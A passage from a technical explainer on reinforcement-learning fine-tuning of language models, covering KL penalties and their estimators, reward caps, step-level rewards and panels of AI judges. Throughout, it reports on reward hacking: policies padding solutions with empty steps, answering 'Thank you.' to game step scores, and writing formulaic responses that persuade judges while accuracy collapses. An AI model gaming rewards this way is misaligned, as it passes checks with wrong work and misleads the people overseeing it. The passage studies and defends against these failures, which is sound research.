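| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
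| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, unlike in the runs with a rule-based reward. But GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so the evaluation could share the reward model's biases.

### Resetting the reference policy

A reference reset periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, so the penalty restarts from zero. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, $k$ rounds with coefficient β give the same policy as one round with β/$k$. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.06.

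Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did more than weaken the penalty. They trained summarizers on TL;DR and measured true reward with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Proxy scores were similar with and without resets, but gold scores were much higher with them. With resets every 200 steps, GRPO's win rate rose from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model. It rose 8 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and did not improve for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

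The researchers attribute the gain to flatter regions of the reward, because the gradient norm fell late in each round, after the proxy score had stopped rising. Neither a lower fixed β nor one that fell over time matched the resets. Resets made little difference to DPO, which got up to 1.4 points worse with Pythia and up to 1.8 points better with Qwen. The researchers suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks the policy could exploit.

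These experiments tested resets only with learned reward models. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the exact optimum after any number of resets has the same ratio of correct responses to errors the verifier accepts as the original reference policy. With any reward, if the policy has already begun to use an exploit, the next reset makes the exploit part of the reference policy, and the penalty then makes the exploit harder to train away. Developers should check a sample of responses before each reset.

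### What developers do

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty from verifiable-reward training, but some still use it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from DeepSeek, describes training with a KL penalty whose strength depends on the domain. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in areas such as mathematics.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) omit the KL penalty in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, citing the recipe for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as a precedent. The table also includes choices attributed to other developers by Ackermann and colleagues and by Lambert.

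| Model or recipe | KL penalty toward the reference policy | Stated reason | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, but weak or absent in some domains | Better results in mathematics | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| DAPO | Dropped | None given in this account | Dong and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 | Dropped | To let the policy move further from the base model | Ackermann and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Dropped | Faster improvement | Lambert |
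| Kimi K2 | Accounts conflict | Stability, in the account that says it was kept | Ackermann and colleagues; Lambert |
| Kimi K3 | None | None given in this account | Lambert |
| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | Dropped after testing | A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward | Lambert, who worked on it |

The two accounts of Kimi K2 may refer to different penalties. A developer can penalize distance from the original model or from the version that generated the latest responses, and people may call either one a KL penalty. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the makers of the leading closed models haven't said publicly whether they use a KL penalty.

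Lambert says the penalty matters less now because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. That may be true on average, but policies do exploit weak verifiers, as in the train puzzles. A better reason to drop the penalty with a pass-or-fail check is that it wouldn't fix the balance between exploits and correct answers, as the derivation above shows. This reason doesn't apply to AI judges or other graded rewards.

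### Staying close to the policy that generated the data

Developers who drop the reference policy may still need to control how far the policy moves from the sampling policy, which generated the current batch of responses. Training often makes several updates on each batch, and large systems keep generating responses while the weights change. As updates accumulate, the batch becomes less representative of what the current policy would generate.

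*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small experiments in which GRPO trained models from scratch, with no reference model. A KL penalty toward the sampling policy, with a coefficient of 0.04, kept training stable. Without it, GRPO's error grew during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty can't have been protecting earlier abilities, because the models had none.

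Other methods exclude responses from training when they have become too unlikely under the current policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* computes the log ratio of the sampling policy's probability to the current policy's for each token and averages it over the response. For example, if the sampling policy gave each token a probability of 50 percent and the current policy gives it 25 percent, the average is 0.69. The algorithm ignores a response if this average exceeds a threshold and the response has a negative advantage. It never removes responses with positive advantages, so it does nothing about errors that the verifier rewards.

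Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi use related filters on individual tokens. He argues that tool use has made distance from the sampling policy the more urgent problem, because agents may take 20 or more turns before receiving a reward. In the TMax experiments, instability increased when agents took more than 10 turns and did not appear when they took fewer than 5.

A KL penalty toward the original reference policy can also help here. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained 4- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with generation lagging well behind training. Training was unstable without the penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilized it if they implemented the penalty in one of two ways.

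### When training and generation disagree

Even immediately after an update, the sampling policy may not match the policy in training. Developers usually generate responses with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software. Because of small numerical differences, the same weights give slightly different probabilities in the two programs. The gap tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because the same token may go through different subnetworks in the two programs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore records which subnetworks are used during generation and uses the same ones in training.

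Dong and colleagues explain how this mismatch can change what training optimizes. Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the intended objective and $\rho$ the ratio of its training probability to its inference probability. Ignoring clipping, the objective that training actually follows is approximately

$$J'=J+\sum \mathrm{Cov}(X,\rho^{-1})$$

where the sum runs over tokens. If the inference software gives a token 11 percent probability and the training software gives it 10, the token appears in the data 10 percent too often. When such errors correlate with the tokens' contributions, they add a false signal, and following it can widen the mismatch. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, it can occur with a perfect verifier.

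They tested the explanation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on math problems. Reweighting tokens to correct the bias slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved validation scores, but didn't remove the mismatch. Clipping individual tokens more strictly, a common way to stabilize training, made the mismatch grow faster, but clipping whole responses didn't.

Better verifiers and stronger reference penalties don't address this cause. When accuracy falls, a developer should check the verifier's reward first. Overoptimization is likely if the reward keeps rising, but a mismatch or another source of instability is more likely if the reward falls too.

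### How to estimate and apply the penalty

Two implementations with the same β can have quite different effects. Software estimates the KL divergence from individual tokens, most often with one of two formulas. If $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is the ratio of a token's reference probability to its current probability, they are

$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the concise summary a probability of 80 percent and the padded one 20 percent, while the trained policy gives each 50 percent. If each summary is treated as a single token, K1 is −0.47 for the concise summary and 0.92 for the padded one, while K3 is 0.13 and 0.32. Both estimators average 0.22 nats, the true divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

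A KL estimate that is right on average doesn't necessarily have the right gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss. Shah and colleagues compared both estimates in the reward and in the loss by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH.

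| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable, with the better scores |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of a different divergence | Stable, with lower scores |

K1 fails as a loss term because its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so it adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. K3, GRPO's usual loss term, does pull the policy back, but its gradient is that of the per-token forward KL divergence. Forward KL averages over tokens drawn from the reference policy instead of the current one, so it penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to tokens that the reference policy uses.

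With the Qwen model and β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 64.0 percent on the MATH500 test set, and K3 in the loss scored 61.3 percent. On college physics questions, which weren't part of the training, the scores were 50.8 and 42.9 percent. The Llama model gained more in mathematics than outside it. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with either version. All these runs used a checker that the researchers treated as exact, so they don't show which version protects better against a bad reward.

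*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss and multiplies it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's. On freshly sampled tokens, this gives the correct per-token gradient, $-\log u\,\nabla\log\pi$. The correction is largest for tokens that have become much rarer. When a token is 1,000 times less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, plain K3 weights its gradient by 999, and the corrected version weights it by 6.9.

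A third estimate, K2, is half the square of the log ratio and has the same correct gradient when used in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) recommends it for diffusion language models, which don't write one token after another. These models have to score whole responses, which can make the exponential in K3 unmanageably large.

Ackermann and colleagues put their library's standard KL estimate in the loss, so the estimator may have caused part of their smaller model's drop in accuracy. A developer who finds that a KL penalty hurts should check the estimator and its placement before blaming the penalty itself.

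### Diversity and forgetting

Verifiable-reward training can raise the chance of solving a problem in one attempt while lowering the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL penalty causes this drop by discouraging solutions that the reference policy rarely produces. The paper replaces that penalty with forward KL and adds an entropy reward, which encourages the policy to spread probability over more responses. The full method, RAPO, also flattens the reference policy's probabilities for responses with low rewards.

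The RAPO experiments used 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and counted a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.9 percent of the 2024 problems when trained with RAPO, compared with 77.7 percent for the base model and 74.4 percent when trained with GRPO and the usual KL penalty. RAPO without the flattening step reached only 68.8 percent on the 2024 problems but did best on the 2025 problems, with 80.0 percent compared with 71.4 percent for the full method.

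Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the base model's 3-point deficit on the 2024 set amounts to about one problem. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the successes in 1,024 attempts may be lucky guesses. If the GRPO runs used the standard K3 estimate in the loss, their penalty already had a gradient close to that of forward KL, which would make the comparison hard to interpret.

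Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also recommend forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. They argue that the usual penalty narrows the policy, and that without any penalty nothing preserves what the model already knew. Training on samples from the initial policy works like rehearsal and doesn't require a running reference model. They report better results in mathematics and in writing database queries, whether the model gets one attempt or many, and less forgetting on other tasks.

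None of these divergences would reduce the share of accepted responses that are wrong at the exact optimum. Each one penalizes changes in the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so two responses with the same reward end up with the same ratio. With forward KL and a coefficient of 0.1, the example with 30, 3 and 67 percent becomes about 85, 8.5 and 6.5 percent, and one accepted response in 11 is still wrong.

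When errors that the verifier accepts are rare, rewarding entropy makes them more likely relative to correct responses. Suppose one correct response is ten times as likely as one accepted error. If the entropy reward has the same weight as the KL penalty, the correct response becomes only about 3.2 times as likely, according to the formula Deng and colleagues derive. Developers who encourage exploration should therefore look harder for flaws in the verifier.

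Reinforcement learning limits forgetting to some extent even without a penalty. Lambert describes a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training on the policy's own responses led to solutions closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did. KL divergence on the new task's data predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Since reinforcement learning can still cause some forgetting, KL divergence is worth measuring even when it isn't penalized (β = 0).

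UK AISI found that a KL penalty can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful to what it does, which can make oversight harder.

### Choosing whether to use the penalty

With a pass-or-fail verifier, a developer can start without a reference penalty and compare the result with one run that uses a small coefficient, such as 0.001 or 0.005. If training is unstable, the first thing to check is the distance between the current and sampling policies. If the model loses abilities outside the training tasks, adding a reference penalty or samples from the initial policy may be worthwhile.

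When the reward comes from an AI judge, or from a rule that adds points for format, it is safer to start with the KL penalty. The developer should then try several values of β and continue some runs past the planned stopping point, because a penalty that only delays an exploit can look like one that prevents it. They should also estimate true reward independently at several checkpoints in each run. Anyone copying β from another project also needs to know the reward's scale, whether the algorithm normalizes it, which KL estimate the software uses, and whether that estimate enters the reward or the loss.

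## Capping and shaping rewards from verifiers and judges

A reward cap helps only when bad responses score higher than good ones. This never happens with a pass-or-fail verifier, because a wrong response that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Capping a 1-point reward at 0.5 would halve both rewards and leave them equal.

Caps matter again when the policy can increase its total reward by adding steps, as when each reasoning step is scored, or when a judge rates an exploit above honest work. Even then, GRPO's normalization can undo much of the cap's effect.

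### How group normalization changes a cap

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number does not change their advantages. The table shows the advantage of the highest-scoring response in several groups of four responses, with and without this division.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
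|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1.70 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (the same group, capped at 4) | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 (the same group, capped at 3) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

(Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the normalized values for groups of four 13 percent smaller.)

Capping the outlier at 4 cuts its reward from 10 to 4 but lowers its normalized advantage by only a fifth. The cap has a larger effect on the response that scored 3, whose advantage rises from −0.28 to 0.45, so training now encourages it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In that case, a cap has no effect unless it makes the two rewards equal.

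Normalizing rewards within a group caps the advantage any response can receive. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed 1.73, even if a faulty judge gives one response a million points. But normalization also magnifies tiny differences, so scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5.01 give the last response the full 1.73.

This weakens smooth caps in particular. The sigmoid that Fu and colleagues recommend for RLHF turns leads of 4 and 6 points over the reference response into rewards of 0.982 and 0.998. If three responses in a group get 0.982 and one gets 0.998, GRPO again gives the last one an advantage of 1.73. Along with the missing critic, this could help explain why the sigmoid had less effect under GRPO.

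In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They removed the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. In a group of 16, a lone passing response gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each pass in an evenly split group. Without the division, the values are 0.94 and 0.5.

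Without the division, a cap's effect carries through to the advantage, so capping the outlier at 4 reduces its advantage from 6 to 1.5. A cap that shrinks every prompt's rewards equally may still have little effect, because Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size. Differences between prompts remain, so a group with a trivial spread of scores no longer counts as much as one with a large spread.

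Dropping the division seems to do little harm when the reward is accurate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on grade-school math for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent accuracy in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent in one.

Normalization also matters when developers reduce the reward of suspected exploits. If the only passing response in a group is an error that the verifier accepted, cutting its reward from 1 to 0.1 leaves its advantage at 1.73. Cutting the reward to 0 stops training from encouraging the error, and only a reward below that of an ordinary failure discourages it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already exploiting the verifier in about a quarter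 of its responses. A pass earned 3.5 points and a well-formed failure 0.5. They used a stronger test suite to audit a third of the passing responses, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes.

When caught exploits earned a reward of −2.5, exploitation fell to almost nothing within about ten steps in all three runs. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed it in the one run that tested it. When caught exploits earned the same 0.5 as other failures, exploitation spread to groups with more passes. In these runs, setting the reward below the failure reward mattered more than the size of the gap.

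### Scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Each score has an upper limit, but the total doesn't, because the policy can write more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added such scores to a reward of 5 points for a correct answer. At 0.9 points per step, a correct solution in five steps would earn 9.5 points, while a wrong one with 20 empty steps would earn 18. The policy learned to add such steps, some containing only a single word or an emoji.

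An ordinary ceiling on each step doesn't solve the problem. With a ceiling of 0.5, the 20 empty steps would still earn 10 points, compared with 7.5 for the correct solution. The method that Gao and colleagues call Clip therefore also subtracts the ceiling $\eta$:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Good steps now get zero reward and poor ones get a negative reward, so the policy can't gain by adding steps. The other method, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The total is 0.9, the first step's score, and it stays the same however many steps follow.

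Gao and colleagues tested these rewards by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 Instruct model with PPO for five epochs. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always chooses its most likely next token. Where noted, results for the two rewards that caused a collapse are from earlier epochs.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
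| Plus raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Plus standardized step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| Plus standardized step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but the best result with step scores was less than a point above training on correct answers alone.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 1.3 and the minimum is −0.4. Another step scoring 0.9 would raise the sum to 2.2 but leave the minimum unchanged. The method, PURE, assigns this minimum as the return for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for later steps.

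A 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model averaged 39.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before it was trained on about 8,000 problems. When the reward used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30 percent by training step 80. When it used the minimum step score, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3 percent. Rewarding only correct answers raised the average to 48.3 percent.

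Using the minimum step score only delayed the exploitation. At about training step 270, the policy began to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing. Such a phrase contains no bad step, so its minimum score is high. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it can't detect that a response ends without a solution.

Adding a reward for correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.6 points. The stability is stronger evidence than the higher average, but training still collapsed at step 365 in a run with a general Qwen model and doubled process rewards, after the verifier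 began to accept long, repetitive responses.

These methods need separate testing under GRPO, because Gao and colleagues used PPO and Cheng and colleagues mainly used RLOO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor. Unlike GRPO, neither method divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards.

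*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a reward similar to Delta with the division in place. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, and earned 10 points for success. It also predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy from one step to the next. This second reward could add at most 0.1 points to an attempt, which looks negligible beside the 10 points for success.

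But when every attempt in a group failed, much of the remaining difference between steps came from the prediction reward, and the division magnified that difference. Advantages in these groups reached 5 to 9, versus about 0.1 without the division. They could exceed 1.73 because the software normalized over up to 200 steps. The policy learned to stay where its observations were predictable and stopped completing tasks.

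| Training | Success with division | Success without division |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| With prediction reward | 1.0% | 51.6% |

Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. Most settings had a single run, so small differences between the other three results mean little, but the collapse recurred at three model sizes. Limiting an attempt's total reward therefore doesn't limit the advantages GRPO computes from it.

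Developers may not need process rewards, which score individual reasoning steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested process rewards based on AI judges, rules and entropy, and none helped on its two datasets.

### Judge scores and rubric totals

A judge's scale already caps the reward, but a wrong answer can still earn the maximum score. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the judge gave scores from 1 to 5, yet one policy's accuracy still collapsed.

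Finer scales create another problem under GRPO. Scores of 92, 93, 94 and 95 out of 100 produce the same advantages as scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, although the first set may differ only because of noise in the judge. A cap at 90 would remove the noise by making the first four scores equal, but that prompt would provide no training signal. Dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps small score differences small in the advantages.

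Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their judge gave an overall score from 0 to 10, which they divided by 10 and clipped to between 0 and 1. The clip changes the score only if the judge returns a number outside its scale. The overall score's weight in the reward is the more important limit. They averaged the overall score with a rubric score and, where a prompt had checkable constraints, the share of these that the response met, so it made up at most half of the reward, or a third with constraints. They also reduced its weight to zero over 800 steps.

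They subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then multiplied the result by 6 to keep updates a normal size. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then give advantages of −3, 0 and 3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The average benchmark score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 51.4 to 60.1. The experiments didn't test the clip or the weights separately, so they don't show whether either reduced overoptimization.

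Rubric totals differ from step scores because the policy can't add criteria, but it can still persuade the judge that it has met the existing ones. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward always lay between 0 and 1. They measured how often three stronger judges unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met by a 7-billion-parameter policy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejection rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

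A cap on the total reward limits earned and mistaken credit alike. Suppose one response meets six of ten criteria, and another meets five but gets mistaken credit for three more. A cap at 0.6 gives them the same reward, but it also removes any reward for meeting a seventh criterion. It may work better to split criteria that require several things and score each part separately, since about 36 percent of the mistaken credits went to responses that met only part of such a criterion.

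When a reward has several components, capping the one that is causing problems is usually better than capping the total. Ackermann and colleagues' rule gave up to 3 points for format and 2 for a correct answer. If the total were capped at 3, a well-formatted wrong answer would score the same as a well-formatted correct one. Capping the format points at 1 would give the correct answer 3 points and the wrong one 1. A badly formatted correct answer would also outscore the wrong one.

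### Length terms

Gao and colleagues tested length penalties by adding nonsense or repeated steps to correct solutions. With a constant penalty per step, the padded solutions could still score higher than the originals. If an empty step earns 0.9 points and the penalty is 0.1, the policy gains 0.8 by adding it. Dividing the score by length also failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

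With verifiable rewards, GRPO can give a tiny length penalty a large effect. Suppose four correct answers earn 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 after a length penalty. The shortest gets an advantage of 1.34, and it would get the same advantage if the penalty were ten times larger. If all four answers are wrong, with the same penalties, the shortest still gets that advantage. A penalty that starts only above a length limit avoids this for answers within the limit, because length doesn't change their rewards.

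A hard cut-off goes further and gives no reward to responses over a length limit. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that adapts this limit during training. With a cut-off, a correct answer that is slightly too long gets no reward, just like a wrong one, and a wrong answer gets no extra penalty for being long.

Before adding a length term, developers should check how their training software averages the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is therefore penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer, so wrong answers can grow longer even when the reward itself is sound.

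### Testing whether a cap can help

A developer can find out before training whether a cap could have any effect. The developer first collects a few dozen good responses and a few dozen bad ones, as judged by people or by a check that isn't part of the reward. The bad ones should include exploits from earlier runs and good responses padded with filler, as in Gao and colleagues' test. The developer then scores them all exactly as in training, including the sum over steps and any format or length terms, and plots the two sets of scores together.

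| Where the bad responses score | What a cap would do | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above nearly all good ones | Bring them level with good responses | Cap near the top of the good range |
| Level with good ones | Leave them level | Fix the verifier, judge or rubric |
| Between ordinary and excellent ones | Remove the reward for excellence along with their lead | Improve the judge, or cap only the component at fault |
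| Below good ones | Remove useful differences | Leave the reward uncapped |

The previous section's example of a judge that overrates an exploit shows how much capping can help in the first case. With β = 0.1, capping the exploit's score at that of a correct response raises the optimal policy's accuracy from 6 to about 91 percent. The exploit still makes up the other 9 percent of responses because the cap lowers its score only to that of a correct response, not below it.

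If the plot supports a cap, the next step is to apply it to real groups of responses and compare the advantages before and after. A cap that looks strict on the plot may barely change the advantages if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The developer should also repeat the plot with responses from later checkpoints, since the policy may find exploits that nobody thought to include.

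### Losing the difference between good and excellent

A cap low enough to stop an exploit may also stop the policy from learning to do excellent work. If a judge scores essays from 0 to 10 and exploits earn 9 or 10, a cap at 8 gives a competent essay and an outstanding one the same reward. That may be acceptable for a customer-service model that mainly needs to avoid poor answers, but not for a model that has to write well.

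A cap removes more of the training signal as the policy improves. Once every response in a group reaches the cap, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO removes such groups from training. Developers should track the share of groups in which every response has reached the cap. If that share becomes large while independent evaluations still show room for improvement, they need a better judge or harder prompts, because raising the cap would reward exploits again.

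A smooth cap still rewards excellent responses somewhat more than good ones, but it also leaves exploits scoring somewhat higher than good responses. Standard GRPO can magnify that gap when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers who want a smooth cap should therefore remove this division, while those who keep the division need a hard cap that gives exploits the same score as good responses.

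## Panels of AI judges and penalties for disagreement

When a judge overrates a bad response, developers can add more judges and train on their average score or majority verdict. They can also subtract a penalty when the judges disagree. As with reward-model ensembles in RLHF, neither method removes errors that all the judges share. AI judges often work from the same prompt or rubric, which is another source of shared errors.

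### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose each of $J$ judges gives a score equal to a response's true quality plus an error. If all the errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab give the panel's effective size as

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

A panel's effective size is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ have an effective size of about 1.5, and adding more such judges cannot raise it above $1/\rho$, or about 1.7.

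In the formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Two judges with uncorrelated errors still give correlated scores if both respond to quality. If quality varies as much as each judge's error does, their scores correlate at 0.5. Estimating $\rho$ therefore requires an independent measure of each response's quality.

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective size of a panel of four reward models from three model families, using responses from two small language models. The panel was worth 1.56 independent judges on one model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. These figures are uncertain because quality was measured with a fifth reward model. That model's own independent mistakes look like errors shared by the other four, which makes the panel seem smaller than it is, while any mistakes it shares with them go unnoticed and make the panel seem larger.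 Afrin and Shihab also cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Each judge's error can be split into a common-mode error $c$, which all the judges share, and an individual error $u_j$. Averaging the scores reduces the individual errors but leaves $c$ unchanged. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal $c$ either, because $c$ shifts every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores depend only on the individual errors.

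The table shows the result for five judges, each with an error variance of 1. Disagreement is the average variance of the five scores for one response, assuming no judge is consistently stricter than the others.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
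| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last two columns always add up to 1. For judges of a given accuracy, the panel's average is least reliable when the judges agree most.

A disagreement penalty can even help a bad response. Suppose five judges all give a padded essay 8 out of 10, while an unusual but better essay gets 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The padded essay leads by 1 point on average. The better essay's scores have a variance of 2, so a penalty weight of 0.5 lowers its score from 7 to 6 and doubles the padded essay's lead to 2 points.

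Developers can't detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone. If five judges each give an essay an 8, the essay might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 4 and all the judges overrate it by 4 points. Developers need outside evidence, such as a human rating or an exact check, to tell these cases apart.

Agreement between judges from different developers doesn't prove a verdict correct either. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, used one Claude and one GPT model as judges, and they agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. Human annotators then labeled a small set of mostly difficult cases and confirmed 18 of the 23 verdicts on which the judges had agreed. The error rate on ordinary cases is probably lower, but a check that flags only disagreements would have missed the other five verdicts, which may be errors.

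### How much panels help with selection

Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on grade-school math problems. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each method of combining the judges' scores selected one. An exact check then showed whether the selected answer was correct.

About 37 percent of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among their 32 candidates. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, compared with 10.8 percent for an uncertainty penalty and 7.5 percent for the single judge that had done best on separate data. None of the combination rules was reliably better than the plain average. Averaging all five judges beat the mean result of the five used individually by a modest 2.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging also reduced how much the judges overrated the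 chosen answer.

In a separate pilot, they tested whether disagreement could help choose training data for DPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for three rounds, either on the prompts where the judges disagreed most or on random prompts. A held-out judge scored the disagreement method higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023 (95 percent interval −0.023 to 0.069), so the pilot doesn't establish whether the method helps. Both versions used the panel's average to label the pairs, so selecting different prompts couldn't correct a preference that all the judges shared.

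### Training against a panel

Choosing among 32 answers puts much less pressure on judges than training does. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of math problems. They asked a judge whether each answer was correct and used the log probability of "yes" as the reward. At first the policy judged its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers.

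When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy began to write formulaic responses meant to persuade the judge rather than solve the problem. The researchers then added three judges from other model families, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral, and averaged the log probabilities from all four. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the panel's score rose, because the policy had learned to write responses that most of the judges accepted.

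This panel's score already included a kind of disagreement penalty, which made it fairly cautious but didn't prevent the collapse. The score averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, so a low probability from one judge has extra influence. If three judges give a correct answer 99 percent probability and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the plain average is about 75 percent, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had given it 31 percent.

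*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning easily exploits AI judges of math answers when the judges get no worked examples, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions.

### When every judge rejects the same correct answers

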